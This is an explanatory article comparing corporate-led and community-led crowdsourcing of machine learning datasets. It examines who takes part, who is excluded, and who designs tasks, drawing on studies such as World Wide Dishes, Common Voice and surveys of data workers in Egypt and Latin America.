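# Top-down and bottom-up crowdsourcing of machine learning datasets, and how well each includes marginalised communities

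## What are top-down and bottom-up crowdsourcing?

In machine learning, crowdsourcing means building a dataset from contributions by many people, paid or unpaid. The dataset may contain text, images, recordings or human judgements, and developers use it to train or test models. In top-down crowdsourcing, a company or research team (the requester) sets the task and contracts workers to do it, usually through a platform or an outsourcing company. In bottom-up crowdsourcing, also called community-led collection, any member of a community may contribute, and contributors help shape what the project collects and how.

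In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two forms mainly by whether a company acts as an intermediary. Top-down crowdsourcing "typically involves a corporate intermediary", such as Scale AI or Amazon Mechanical Turk, which contracts community members as data workers and directs their work. Bottom-up crowdsourcing engages community members directly and can do without the intermediary. People can join a bottom-up project without formal employment as data workers, they have room to shape parts of the research, and most of the labour tends to be voluntary. Volunteering is the least strict part of this definition, and the paper omits it when restating the definition later, so a project that pays its contributors can still count as bottom-up.

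### Why models need data from people

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, traces the data used in each stage of a language model's training to the people who produced it. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of web pages, books and code, which people wrote for their own purposes. Instruction tuning then uses pairs of requests and good answers, and alignment uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Models now generate a growing share of the data for these later stages, often by imitating a larger model that learned from people.

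Companies still buy human-made training data. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells it, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). It plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", gives one reason for the demand. A computer can check whether code runs, but nobody has a comparable test for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like.

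### What the web leaves out

Scraping the web is far cheaper than commissioning data, but the web represents the world unevenly. Most developers draw at least partly on Common Crawl, an archive of monthly web snapshots that grew from a crowdsourced list of addresses in 2008. English dominates the archive. A minority of users writes most of what is online, and those users come disproportionately from rich Western countries. mC4, a multilingual dataset drawn from the archive, nominally covers 101 languages, but it holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and a tiny fraction of that in Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak.

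Hall and colleagues point out that archives and websites are less likely to hold digital records of marginalised groups, meaning groups with little power over how others record them. Some of this gap predates the internet. In much of Africa, for example, European colonisers kept the historical record. The records that do exist often leave out local differences. One large food dataset assigns a single dish called "pottage" to eight African countries, although each country has its own version with its own ingredients.

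Developers then filter the scraped data, which skews it further. A common method for text is to train a small model on Wikipedia and discard scraped pages to which the model assigns too low a probability. This keeps pages that read like Wikipedia and tends to remove those in minority dialects. Filtering also tends to remove text in languages that the sorting software cannot reliably identify.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the same effect in images. They audited a filter built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers. The filter keeps a pair if the lists' cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, passes a threshold. Hong and colleagues ran it on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the web, with the threshold set to keep the top 30%. In a sample of 100,000 pairs,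 English captions passed 48% of the time, which works out to a rise in their share of the data from 35.5% to about 57%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" failed more often than captions with other identity terms. Among images with a single face, those that software classed as male outnumbered those it classed as female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for this pattern, in which groups that were already scarce lose a larger share of their examples.

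The pattern has exceptions. Among racial groups, the filter kept images that CLIP associates with Black people at the highest rate and those it associates with Asian people at the lowest, with white people in between. The audit is also limited because Hong and colleagues inferred every group from keywords, face-analysis software or web addresses, and they could not rule out that some websites write better captions. Language explains part of the bias towards Western countries, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the gap between Western and other countries shrank, though it did not always close.

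*FineVision* (2025) cites earlier work in which English-only filtering weakened a model's cultural understanding and hurt its performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups, but raised its scores on Western-centred tests. A developer may therefore never notice these harms from such test scores.

### The conventional pipeline

Requesters commission data partly to fill such gaps. The usual method is top-down and begins with a specification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises requesters to state exactly what workers will rate, on what scale and by what criteria, then to write guidelines with worked examples and test them on a small pilot group. On a platform, the requester also sets the number of workers and the time allowed (*In Crowd Veritas*, 2025).

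Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, distinguish two main kinds of intermediary. A platform splits the job into small tasks for scattered individuals and manages them mostly through software. An outsourcing company has human managers, often specialises in one kind of data, and charges more per item, which many machine learning firms pay because they expect better quality. A job can also pass through more than one intermediary. Microsoft runs a task platform called UHRS, but workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker or Appen. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, found that these vendors handle registration, payment and support. Anthropic likewise relies on several platforms to engage and manage its data workers, according to a company statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

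Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowdsourcing platform, in 2005 and closed it permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific are among the firms now recruiting people to train models (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Mechanical Turk paid a few cents a task, while the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert labelling.

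Screening determines who can see a task. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), a project that collected conversations with AI assistants, workers on Mechanical Turk had to live in the United States, Great Britain or Australia, have finished at least 1,000 tasks, and have had 98% of their work approved. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) required less experience but added an English comprehension exam with a pass mark of 90. These are reasonable guards against careless work, but *SimulatorArena*'s requirements also excluded newcomers to the platform and anyone living outside those three countries, regardless of their knowledge.

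The requester or intermediary then allocates the items, usually giving each to more than one person. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a project on spotting personal information in many languages, assigned at least two annotators to every task and sent 10–15% of the results for review. Many requesters also include items whose answers they already know, and flag workers who miss too many. Others pay reviewers to check the work. *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of web-searching AI, used a labelling company and 30 graduates. Two review teams examined each graduate's work and competed for a $20 bonus, with 80% going to the more useful team.

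Aggregation combines several people's labels for one item into a single label, by majority vote, by averaging, or by a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable workers. This removes most of the disagreement between labellers. Pay can discourage disagreement before aggregation. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a workforce in which task designers write the guidelines, more than 100 freelancers do the labelling, and reviewers audit them. The freelancers earn bonuses for agreeing with the reviewers, so a freelancer who sees an emotion differently from the reviewer has a financial reason not to say so.

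Payment and delivery come last. On Mechanical Turk the requester had 30 days to approve or reject finished work, after which approval was automatic. The money may then take more than a month to reach the worker. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that Clickworker held UHRS earnings for 39 days before passing them to PayPal, and that they reached the worker's card only at the start of the next month. The data goes to the client, whose name the worker may never learn. Katya, a writer who appears under a pseudonym in the feature from 凤凰网, passed an interview with an AI and agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and checklists for judging them. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

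### The community-led sequence

A bottom-up project has many of the same stages, but different people are in charge of them. Hall and colleagues describe the stages of World Wide Dishes, a food dataset they built with volunteers. A few organisers drafted a data collection form and a website. They then recruited community ambassadors, people from each region who would find contributors, help them and speak for them. Before collection opened, focus groups identified topics missing from the form, and the organisers added questions about them.

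Ambassadors recruited contributors through their own social networks and existing research communities. Contributors read about the project, gave consent, and filled in the form, with or without an account. They still had to be over 18 and write mostly in English, but ambassadors helped with translation and sometimes filled in the form for them.

The two sequences differ most in how entries are checked. The organisers had no list of known answers. Ambassadors reviewed entries from their own regions and asked contributors about anything that looked inconsistent, and nobody tried to settle which version of a dish was the true one or where it originated. The organisers removed duplicates and images with doubtful licences, then published the dish data without personal details. Instead of a payment stage, Hall and colleagues describe a leaderboard of countries and public credit for contributors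 who wanted it.

### An early halfway house

Google researchers had described and tested this contrast several years earlier, in 2018. *Community-Driven Crowdsourcing*, by Funk, Tseng and colleagues, criticised "transactional" crowdsourcing, in which remote workers perform a task that the modellers alone have designed. It tested whether local software developers could do better at rating the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia discussions. A comment was "toxic" if it was hateful, aggressive or disrespectful enough that someone would probably leave the conversation.

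Comments were rated under three arrangements. A vendor's workers gave ten ratings to each of 4,500 comments, at 11.7 cents a rating. In Singapore, contractors built simple apps, and student volunteers used them for an hour in return for an office tour and a canvas bag. They produced 11,809 ratings at 91 cents each. Then, in Colombo, four teams of three Sri Lankan developers had a week to build an app and a month to find people to use it. One team's app presented the comments as mushrooms that a travelling tribe had to judge safe or poisonous. Another rewarded ratings with memes. Together the teams collected 69,042 ratings at 6.3 cents each.

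The ratings were cheap and plentiful, but their quality is harder to judge. They matched Google's expected answers on about 77% of the check items, while random guessing would have matched 48% to 64%, depending on the team. Funk and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the vendor. Their cost figures exclude Google's engineering, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not control for country or data quality. They also warn that a team's choice of incentives might attract some kinds of people more than others.

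The division of control matters more here. The developers chose the game, the recruits, the rewards and which ratings to submit. Google chose the question and held the answer key, and the developers earned larger awards when their ratings agreed more closely with it. Google therefore still defined toxicity, even though the project drew on local people and their ingenuity. If people in Colombo had a different sense of what counts as disrespectful, the scoring would have treated the difference as error and lowered the developers' awards.

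### One label, several choices

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" each cover at least four choices: who recruits, who designs the task, who gets paid and who owns the result. These choices can be made separately. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig work in India, proposes doing so. Local non-profits and self-help groups would recruit people and teach them digital skills, data vendors from outside the community would supply the tasks and write the marking rules, and a platform company would match workers to tasks and pay them.

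Existing projects are just as mixed. Hall and colleagues' bottom-up examples include Masakhane, a research effort on machine translation for African languages, and Aya, a multilingual text project from the company Cohere. They class the image dataset ORBIT as top-down, but praise it for using a labelling company that trains its staff. The table compares ORBIT with World Wide Dishes, the Sri Lankan project and three datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, all three from the review of human-centred language models.

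| Project | Who recruits | Who sets the task | What contributors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Peking University, which hired 28 annotators | The university's researchers | Wages |
| ORBIT | Enlabeler, a labelling company | The research team | Wages and skills training |
| PRISM | Oxford researchers, through Prolific, with a focus on under-represented countries | The researchers | Payment through the platform |
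| Sri Lankan toxicity ratings | Local developers | Google, with games by the developers | T-shirts, stickers and the like; cash for the developers |
| OpenAssistant | LAION, a German non-profit | LAION | Nothing; they volunteer |
| World Wide Dishes | Community ambassadors | The organisers, with changes from contributors | Credit by name, if they want it |

Only the first and last rows are close to purely top-down or bottom-up. Ownership again doesn't match the division into columns. Local people gathered the Sri Lankan ratings, but the ratings were stored behind Google's own interface. World Wide Dishes made its data public, which gives the communities access to it but no special say over who else uses it.

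### Four tests of inclusion

"Inclusion", like "top-down" and "bottom-up", covers several separate questions. Chan, Okolo and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* that drawing more people from poorer countries into data work can fail to change who holds power and who profits. They borrow the term "participation-washing" for projects that gain moral credit simply because people took part. Four tests help separate the questions about inclusion.

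The test of who contributes covers whether people from a marginalised community supply data or labels, how many do, and which members they are. A project that anyone can join may still fail this test. More than 13,000 volunteers joined OpenAssistant, but 89.1% of its annotators identified as male, with a median age of 26.

Coverage is how much of a community's language, culture or experience appears in the dataset, and in what detail. People can contribute a lot to a dataset without adding any coverage of their own community. For example, a worker in Kenya who spends a year labelling American street scenes adds nothing to the coverage of Kenya.

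Community members have decision-making power when they can change the questions, the permitted answers and the way the project settles disagreements, and when they can refuse data collection. Chan and colleagues observe that people debating fair compensation can overlook whether the data should be collected at all.

Judging who benefits means weighing money, skills, credit and systems that work better for the community against the time and knowledge its members gave. Hall and colleagues note that a system's designers often benefit most when it improves. In 2021, Chan and colleagues knew of no successful large-scale scheme that paid people for the continuing use of their data.

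## Who takes part, and who is left out?

No census of data workers exists, so researchers rely on surveys, usually of one or two platforms in a single country. The results vary so much from place to place that there is little point in describing a typical worker.

### The people on the platforms

The newest detailed survey covers Egypt. Raymond and colleagues posted a questionnaire as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024, and 639 people completed it. Of those who gave their details, 76% were men and 74% were aged 18 to 34. About 60% had a bachelor of science or another technical degree. Respondents lived all over Egypt, but mostly in Cairo and Alexandria, which have better internet than the poorer rural regions. Most also knew somebody in the technology sector, usually through a friendship between two men. However, most had found the platforms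 through an internet search, which limits how much these contacts can explain about who takes part.

*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on 477 questionnaires filled in by Brazilian users of Microworkers in 2023. Almost two thirds of these workers were women, a much higher share than in the Egyptian survey. Both surveys used the same platform, so the gap probably has more to do with the two countries. Raymond and colleagues suggest that worries about online safety, weak legal protection and cultural constraints may keep Egyptian women away. They also cite a 2018 International Labour Organization report, based on 3,500 workers in 75 countries, in which women made up one in five data workers in developing countries, so Egypt may be closer to the norm than Brazil.

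Education varies less. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) found high educational attainment among data workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, alongside widespread economic hardship. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) surveyed 100 workers in 16 countries, all of whom worked on their own computers and were proficient in English. The study treats these as signs of higher social status, partly because not every public school in the region teaches a foreign language. A data worker in Caracas may therefore be fairly well off by local standards, though poor compared with the requester. Requesters who hire such workers to represent a whole country get mainly the views of its educated residents who are online.

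Platforms reach some people who struggle to get ordinary jobs. Mechanical Turk, which closed in September, once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). Kauffman joined in 2015, when a life-altering illness made it necessary to work from home and few employers allowed it. Single parents, carers and disabled people joined for similar reasons. Kauffman doesn't say how many there were, and objects strongly to how Amazon treated them. Still, a bottom-up project that runs for one month can't offer comparable work to people who need to earn a living from home.

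Prolific, one of the platforms still recruiting, has 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 2,500 of these workers on 28 July 2026 without setting demographic quotas. British workers are 32% of the three-country pool but made up 71% of the sample. Workers with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in every country. The paper doesn't explain the British surplus, though one possible reason is the hour at which the task went live. The surplus shows that a platform's membership is a poor guide to who actually answers, because without quotas the places go to whoever is online and responds quickly.

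A few people also do much of the work. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 Prolific workers who use ChatGPT at least weekly and who had made some 713,000 submissions between them. The Gini coefficient for submissions per worker was 0.575, on a scale where 0 means everybody submits the same amount and values approach 1 when one person submits everything.

### Rules that keep people out

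Prolific accepts residents of 36 countries: most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, plus Brazil and Croatia. No African country is on the list, and neither are India, China and Indonesia. Someone from an unsupported country can join after moving to a supported one, so Nigerians can take part from London but not from Lagos. Nigerian answers collected through Prolific therefore come from emigrants, who may differ a good deal from people in Nigeria. Everyone else can join a waitlist, but Prolific invites people based on the demographics and skills researchers currently want, not on how long they have waited.

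Other platforms operate almost worldwide and let requesters decide which workers can take their tasks. Tubaro and colleagues describe how companies reserve some of the best-paying tasks for workers who speak a particular language or live in a particular country, most often in North America. People elsewhere move towards worse-paid work such as click farms, which pay them to like and share clients' social media posts. A country can therefore supply many workers to the industry without those workers having access to the tasks that require judgement.

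Payment is another obstacle. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that local banks refused to deal with PayPal, and that the workaround was a post office card with its own charges. Another 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect their earnings. When Mechanical Turk was running, it paid workers in some countries in Amazon gift cards, according to Chávez (2024), who interviewed seven of them for *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*. CrowdGen's *Payout options and fees* lists six ways to collect earnings, including PayPal and bank transfer, but some are unavailable in certain countries. In practice, these rules favour people with a bank account that can receive money from abroad, though none of them names a group to exclude.

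Equipment also affects who can take part. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, points out that developers often build labelling tools for desktop computers first, which favours wealthier workers in the Global North. It also cites work on South Asian women who annotate in secret, on cheap hardware, because their families disapprove. According to earlier research summarised by Tubaro and colleagues, Venezuelan workers contend with power cuts, slow connections and old devices.

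Fraud checks cause problems for workers who share equipment. Hall and colleagues note that a company may flag workers as fraudulent if it suspects that several people are using one account, which is common in homes with a single computer. Under the milder rule in Prolific's *Are multiple accounts per household allowed?*, each member of a household may have an account, but only one may take part in any given study. Prolific defines a household as everyone who shares an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so colleagues in an office or pupils at a school can count as one household. Prolific also requires a phone number and a face scan to open an account. If it later detects suspicious login or device patterns, the worker has to pass another check before continuing. Workers whose accounts go on hold can appeal, but Prolific won't tell them the specific reason because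 the explanation could help cheats.

Requesters have good reason to check that each account belongs to a different person, since ten accounts run by one person would ruin a survey. But these checks prevent two sisters who share an internet connection from both answering the same study, while someone with their own phone, laptop and connection will rarely notice them. The checks also rest on the assumption that each answer should come from one person working alone, which suits an opinion poll better than a question about how a family cooks.

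Some intermediaries, however, recruit underprivileged people. Tubaro and colleagues mention an Argentine "impact-sourcing" organisation that hires them and gives them office space. Top-down crowdsourcing can therefore reach people with no computer or desk of their own, if the intermediary is willing to bear the cost.

### World Wide Dishes

Hall and colleagues built their food dataset partly to reach people who would never sign up as data workers. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at Oxford, started the project in October 2023 and invited researchers and volunteers from African machine learning groups to lead it jointly. The website opened in February 2024, ambassadors joined in March, and most of the data collection took place in April.

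The roles of contributor, ambassador and organiser overlapped. Ambassadors also submitted dishes, and organisers served as ambassadors for their home regions while running the website, the database and the campaign. This meant the people who could change the form could hear complaints directly from the people filling it in.

Most of the ambassadors' effort went into persuasion. The Egyptian ambassador posted the call on social media repeatedly, got fewer contributions than hoped, and began writing to people individually. The Nigerian ambassador had organised free classes with AI Saturdays Lagos, a volunteer group, for more than six years, and thought people took part because this work had already earned their trust. Some ambassadors were selective about whom they approached, because they were asking friends and relatives to work unpaid.

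The organisers had planned to communicate through mailing lists and official social media accounts. Community members immediately asked for WhatsApp groups instead. The organisers worried about getting work messages on their personal phones, but agreed. Ambassadors then ran the groups in the languages of their regions and decided how to structure the conversations.

Organisers and ambassadors began holding regular online office hours to explain image licences, because contributors were uploading pictures from the internet that the project had no right to publish. The sessions became more sociable over time. Some people came with a dish in mind but no usable photograph, or didn't know which utensils went with the dish, and the group completed the entry together. Contributors also complained about the form, and the organisers changed it.

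Ambassadors had warned that many people back home connected over 2G, an old, slow type of mobile network, so the team designed the site for phones first and kept heavy computing off the user's device. Sixty-two percent of contributors used a phone. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, network restrictions kept contributors off the site, so an ambassador entered their dishes for them. The organisers accepted these entries in French, translated them with software and had a French-speaking organiser check the results.

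Much of the information came from people who never used the website. Contributors rang their mothers, sisters and grandmothers to ask how to make a dish or when the family ate it, because there was no reliable information online about many regional dishes. The Egyptian ambassador timed a call for entries to Ramadan and photographed the food at each evening's breaking of the fast.

By the end of April, the dataset held 372 images and 765 dishes associated with 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. More than 170 people, including 12 organisers, had taken part in the month-long volunteer campaign.

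This history is the organisers' own account, based on recollections that nine of them wrote or recorded some months after the collection ended. What contributors said appears mostly in ambassadors' summaries. Nine of the paper's eleven authors are machine learning researchers. Hall and colleagues are open about this and regard their closeness to the project as an asset, which is reasonable for explaining how ambassadors work. Their account is weaker evidence that contributors found the project as accessible as the organisers did, partly because it leaves out contributors who gave up halfway through the form.

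### How many people make a country?

The project's public leaderboard ranked countries by the number of dishes submitted and also showed how many people had submitted them. The number of dishes per contributor gives a different impression of participation than the ranking does.

| Country | Dishes | Contributors | Dishes per contributor | Organiser from that country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 103 | 22 | 4.7 | Yes |
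| Kenya | 87 | 21 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Algeria | 85 | 4 | 21.3 | Yes |
| South Africa | 82 | 15 | 5.5 | Yes |
| India | 62 | 14 | 4.4 | No |
| Cameroon | 52 | 17 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Uganda | 40 | 9 | 4.4 | No |
| Philippines | 33 | 1 | 33.0 | No |
| United States | 33 | 10 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Egypt | 28 | 5 | 5.6 | Yes |

In eight of the ten countries, contributors supplied between three and six dishes each. Algeria and the Philippines are far outside that range. Algeria has almost as many dishes as Kenya, but they come from four people, compared with 21 in Kenya. If those four grew up in the same city, the dataset would present that city's cooking as Algerian cooking. The Philippines, an archipelago with more than a hundred languages, has one contributor. All 33 of that person's entries could be accurate and still cover only what one person likes, remembers and knows how to describe.

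Checking suffers too. The site encouraged contributors to review entries from their own region, and a lone contributor has no compatriots to do it.

The contributor counts probably understate how many people's knowledge went into the dataset, because relatives helped and ambassadors sometimes filled in the form for others. Even so, contributions were concentrated. Hall and colleagues thank six contributors by name for supplying more than 20% of the dataset. The leaderboard may have encouraged this, because one enthusiast could move a country up by adding more dishes, whereas recruiting a second person who submitted nothing new would not have moved it.

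The figure of 106 countries also needs careful reading, because the ten countries on the leaderboard account for about 600 dishes and the other 96 have only a handful each on average. Africa has 512 dishes, South America 11 and Oceania 3. This imbalance is understandable in a project led largely from African research networks, and the dataset fills a gap left by web scraping. But a developer would learn very little from it about a model's knowledge of South American food.

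Having more contributors doesn't guarantee balanced coverage either. Nigeria led on both counts, yet its ambassador realised that dishes from the Hausa, one of the country's three major ethnic groups, were under-represented. The ambassador contacted a Hausa acquaintance, who shared the website with others in the community. Hall and colleagues don't say how many Hausa dishes were added as a result. The ambassador noticed the gap because a Nigerian would expect to see Hausa food in a list of Nigerian dishes, not because a quota or automatic check flagged it. An organiser from elsewhere would have had little reason to suspect a gap in the country with the most entries.

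### Common Voice

Volunteers can join Common Voice without an employer, an invitation or an ambassador, but the project sets them a fixed task. Mozilla started it in 2017 to build free datasets of recorded speech, and by December 2025 it was collecting recordings in more than 250 languages. A volunteer reads a supplied sentence aloud, then other volunteers listen and vote on whether the recording is correct. A recording is validated once it has two votes in favour.

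Volunteers can give their gender, age and accent, but many don't. Release 23.0 of the English dataset contains about 2.5 million clips from 98,579 speakers. According to *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), which used that release, 36% of the speakers gave no age, and 39% fell into a group that combines undefined, non-binary and transgender speakers. The known genders, ages and accents are unevenly distributed. The study then limited its gender analysis to men and women, which made the measurement more reliable but excluded volunteers who had said they were non-binary, along with those who had left the question blank.

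Gender records are even less complete for Pashto, which some 60 million people speak. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) found that 98% of speakers in release 23 had not stated a gender. Volunteers, perhaps especially women, may have good reasons to leave it out, since anyone can download their recordings. But nobody can tell from such data whether women took part at all. Some 37% of the speakers were in their twenties.

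The collection then grew from about 108,000 clips to about 2.4 million in release 24. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) analysed the larger version and found that people in their twenties and thirties had recorded 79% of the clips, and people aged 60 or over less than 0.1%. The study attributes this to the usual pattern of digital participation, in which crowdsourcing attracts young and well-connected people, and warns that the imbalance could become permanent without targeted outreach. The two studies' age figures can't show a trend, since one counts speakers and the other clips, but growth clearly didn't give older people a substantial share of the recordings.

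The task itself may also exclude people. Reading sentences aloud requires literacy, which rules out some of the speakers whose language is least likely to appear on the web. Collecting unscripted speech instead doesn't remove the bias. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes a dataset of Kenyan languages in which 3,381 of 4,677 contributors recorded unscripted speech, and 64% of all contributors had tertiary education. People aged 18 to 29 made up 39% of the total, or about 65% of those whose age the project recorded. Men outnumbered women by 48% to 41% overall, though women were the majority among Kikuyu speakers.

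### The gatekeeper objection

In research with communities, a gatekeeper is a community member who helps outsiders contact other members. Gatekeepers mostly know people like themselves, so an outsider who enters a community through a computer scientist is likely to meet that person's students, colleagues and relatives, and may mistake them for the whole community.

World Wide Dishes is open to this objection. Seven of the ten countries on its leaderboard had their own organiser, though Sudan and Japan also had organisers and didn't make the list. The team recruited through machine learning and open science networks, and contributors were aged 19 to 62, with an average age of 31.5. Hall and colleagues say they chose volunteers over professional data workers partly to reach older people and a wide socioeconomic range. The ages give only modest evidence that they reached older people, and the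 socioeconomic range can't be checked because the project asked for age and nationality but not income or schooling. Other collections are also uneven, including SEA-VL, a community-built image dataset for Southeast Asia whose contributions skew towards Indonesia and Singapore.

Hall and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, the worry that a university will use a local contact to extract data and then leave. Their ambassadors belonged to the research team, changed the form and, in many cases, co-wrote the paper. This is a good answer to that worry, but it doesn't settle which locals become ambassadors. A computer scientist from Algiers is an insider in Algeria but may still know little about what most Algerian households cook.

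The Hausa episode is a better reply. Ambassadors know about people in their community beyond their own contacts, and have some idea of who is missing. An ambassador who notices a missing group can often find one member, who can then find others. But the ambassador has to think of the group and look for it. Hausa people are numerous and well known in Nigeria, whereas an ambassador might overlook a small caste or a stigmatised sexual minority, or notice their absence and prefer not to ask.

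Contributors can also add knowledge from relatives who don't take part themselves. A 25-year-old who phones a grandmother for a recipe brings an older woman's cooking into the dataset, even though she isn't counted as a participant. How much this helps depends on what the project collects. A grandchild can't supply a grandmother's accent for a speech dataset, for example. People also don't always tell their relatives about the experiences that make them marginalised.

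Projects without ambassadors also select who takes part. Open calls are limited to people who happen to see the post and own a suitable phone. The Pashto recordings came through a website open to everyone, yet they contain almost nothing from people over 60. Paid platforms select through country lists, bank accounts and face scans. Ambassadors are useful because a project can choose them. It can appoint a second one in the north when entries come only from the south, or have interviewers telephone people who aren't online, as the African stereotype project SAFARI did.

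To correct gaps in participation in time, a project has to record who is contributing while the collection is still open. *TutlAit v1* (2026), a volunteer speech dataset for Tamazight, a language of Morocco, asked every speaker to state their regional variety at registration. About two thirds of the recorded time was in the Atlas variety, about a third was in Souss, and only three minutes were in the Rif variety. Rif speakers are poorly represented, but organisers of the next round know to look for an ambassador in the Rif.

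## Who designs the task and decides which answers count?

In top-down crowdsourcing, the requester normally sets the questions and the permitted answers in advance. Recruiting people from a group missing from the dataset then does little to improve it.

### Instructions and label lists

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two companies that label images, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. A client who wanted data for a facial recognition model sent the Sofia company personal photos, such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat, with instructions short enough to fit in an email. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, mark it male or female, put it in an age band and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from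 the Middle East, but none of the labels named people from that region.

The annotators didn't object. Ali, who managed the project, called it easy and said nobody had asked a question about it. Miceli and colleagues explain this through Pierre Bourdieu's idea of naturalisation, in which people come to see an arbitrary way of sorting the world as obvious. They may be right, but the annotators may also have kept quiet because the company paid per picture, deadlines were short, and most of them had to answer the researchers in limited English. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with the labels.

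Annotators who had doubts passed them upwards. In Buenos Aires, a question went from annotator to reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. One reviewer remembered being sure of an interpretation until the client rejected it, then concluding that the client had been right.

The researchers saw one project in which annotators wrote the categories themselves. A large Argentine company that was choosing a supplier asked the Buenos Aires team to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a petrol station. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as it watched. Team members worried about what the client expected, and the quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most. Several annotators at both companies said that clear instructions and short label lists made their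 work easier. So a requester who simply removes the label list may get the workers' best guess at the requester's own categories, especially if a contract depends on the work.

Miceli and Posada found similar deference among data workers in Venezuela and Argentina. They also found that label lists reflected the laws and business interests of the requester's country. Hate speech labels mostly covered the groups that United States law protects, which leaves out caste and economic class. Gonzalo, a Latino platform worker, said the requester wouldn't count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark a worker who disagreed as wrong.

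Some lists of labels had no correct answer for certain people. One task offered "male", "female" and "other", but defined "other" as a box with no face in it. Another task, for labelling roads, at first left out people lying on the ground, although some people sleep on the street. Workers on the three platforms that Miceli and Posada studied couldn't add or suggest labels.

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to research that treats annotators' opinions as a contaminant and looks for ways to suppress them. They argue that much of what researchers call worker bias comes from the people who give the instructions. They also doubt that more varied data solves the underlying problem. In 2015, Facebook's software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North American users because their names didn't fit its "real name" policy. Adding Indigenous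 names to the training data would have reduced the errors, but it wouldn't have given those users a say in what counts as a real name or whether Facebook needed the rule.

*How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, published in 2025, places more emphasis on the workers' influence. It covers people who collect and annotate images by demographic category, clothing and other markers of identity. Clients expect them to work quickly and objectively, but they bring their own biases, which are not only a matter of right and wrong answers. The two positions are compatible. The client in Sofia decided that there would be seven ethnicities, and an annotator then decided which faces were "Latino". A more varied workforce would have changed only the annotator's decision.

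Many requesters don't consider the second decision either. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) compares crowdsourcing platforms to piecework in manufacturing, which made unskilled workers interchangeable. Requesters often choose annotators by quality scores and ignore their knowledge and lived experience. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) found that some requesters had naive or untested ideas about workers' identities and abilities, and relied on improvised qualification tasks that didn't respect workers' expertise.

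### When an answer counts as wrong

Label lists limit what workers can enter, and quality checks discourage some of the answers those lists allow. The platforms that Miceli and Posada studied compared workers' answers with their own earlier answers, with answers the requester already held, and with other workers' answers, assuming the most common answer was correct. Workers who scored badly lost access to tasks, and some lost their accounts and the money in them. Many workers shared guides in Spanish that helped them stay close to the majority, so high agreement in such a workforce partly reflects coordination.

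These checks are part of a wider practice in which companies use software to measure and observe data workers as they work. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency, GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews to describe this practice.

Requesters often check annotators with golden questions, which are items with known answers, but these work well only for some subjects. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), they need certain answers and should resemble the rest of the data. If opinion on an item splits evenly, a requester can't use it to tell a careful annotator from one who clicks at random. The two conditions conflict when the subject is contested. If communities disagree about much of a toxicity dataset, the items with certain answers aren't typical of it. A requester who uses a contested item as a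 golden question penalises annotators on one side of the disagreement.

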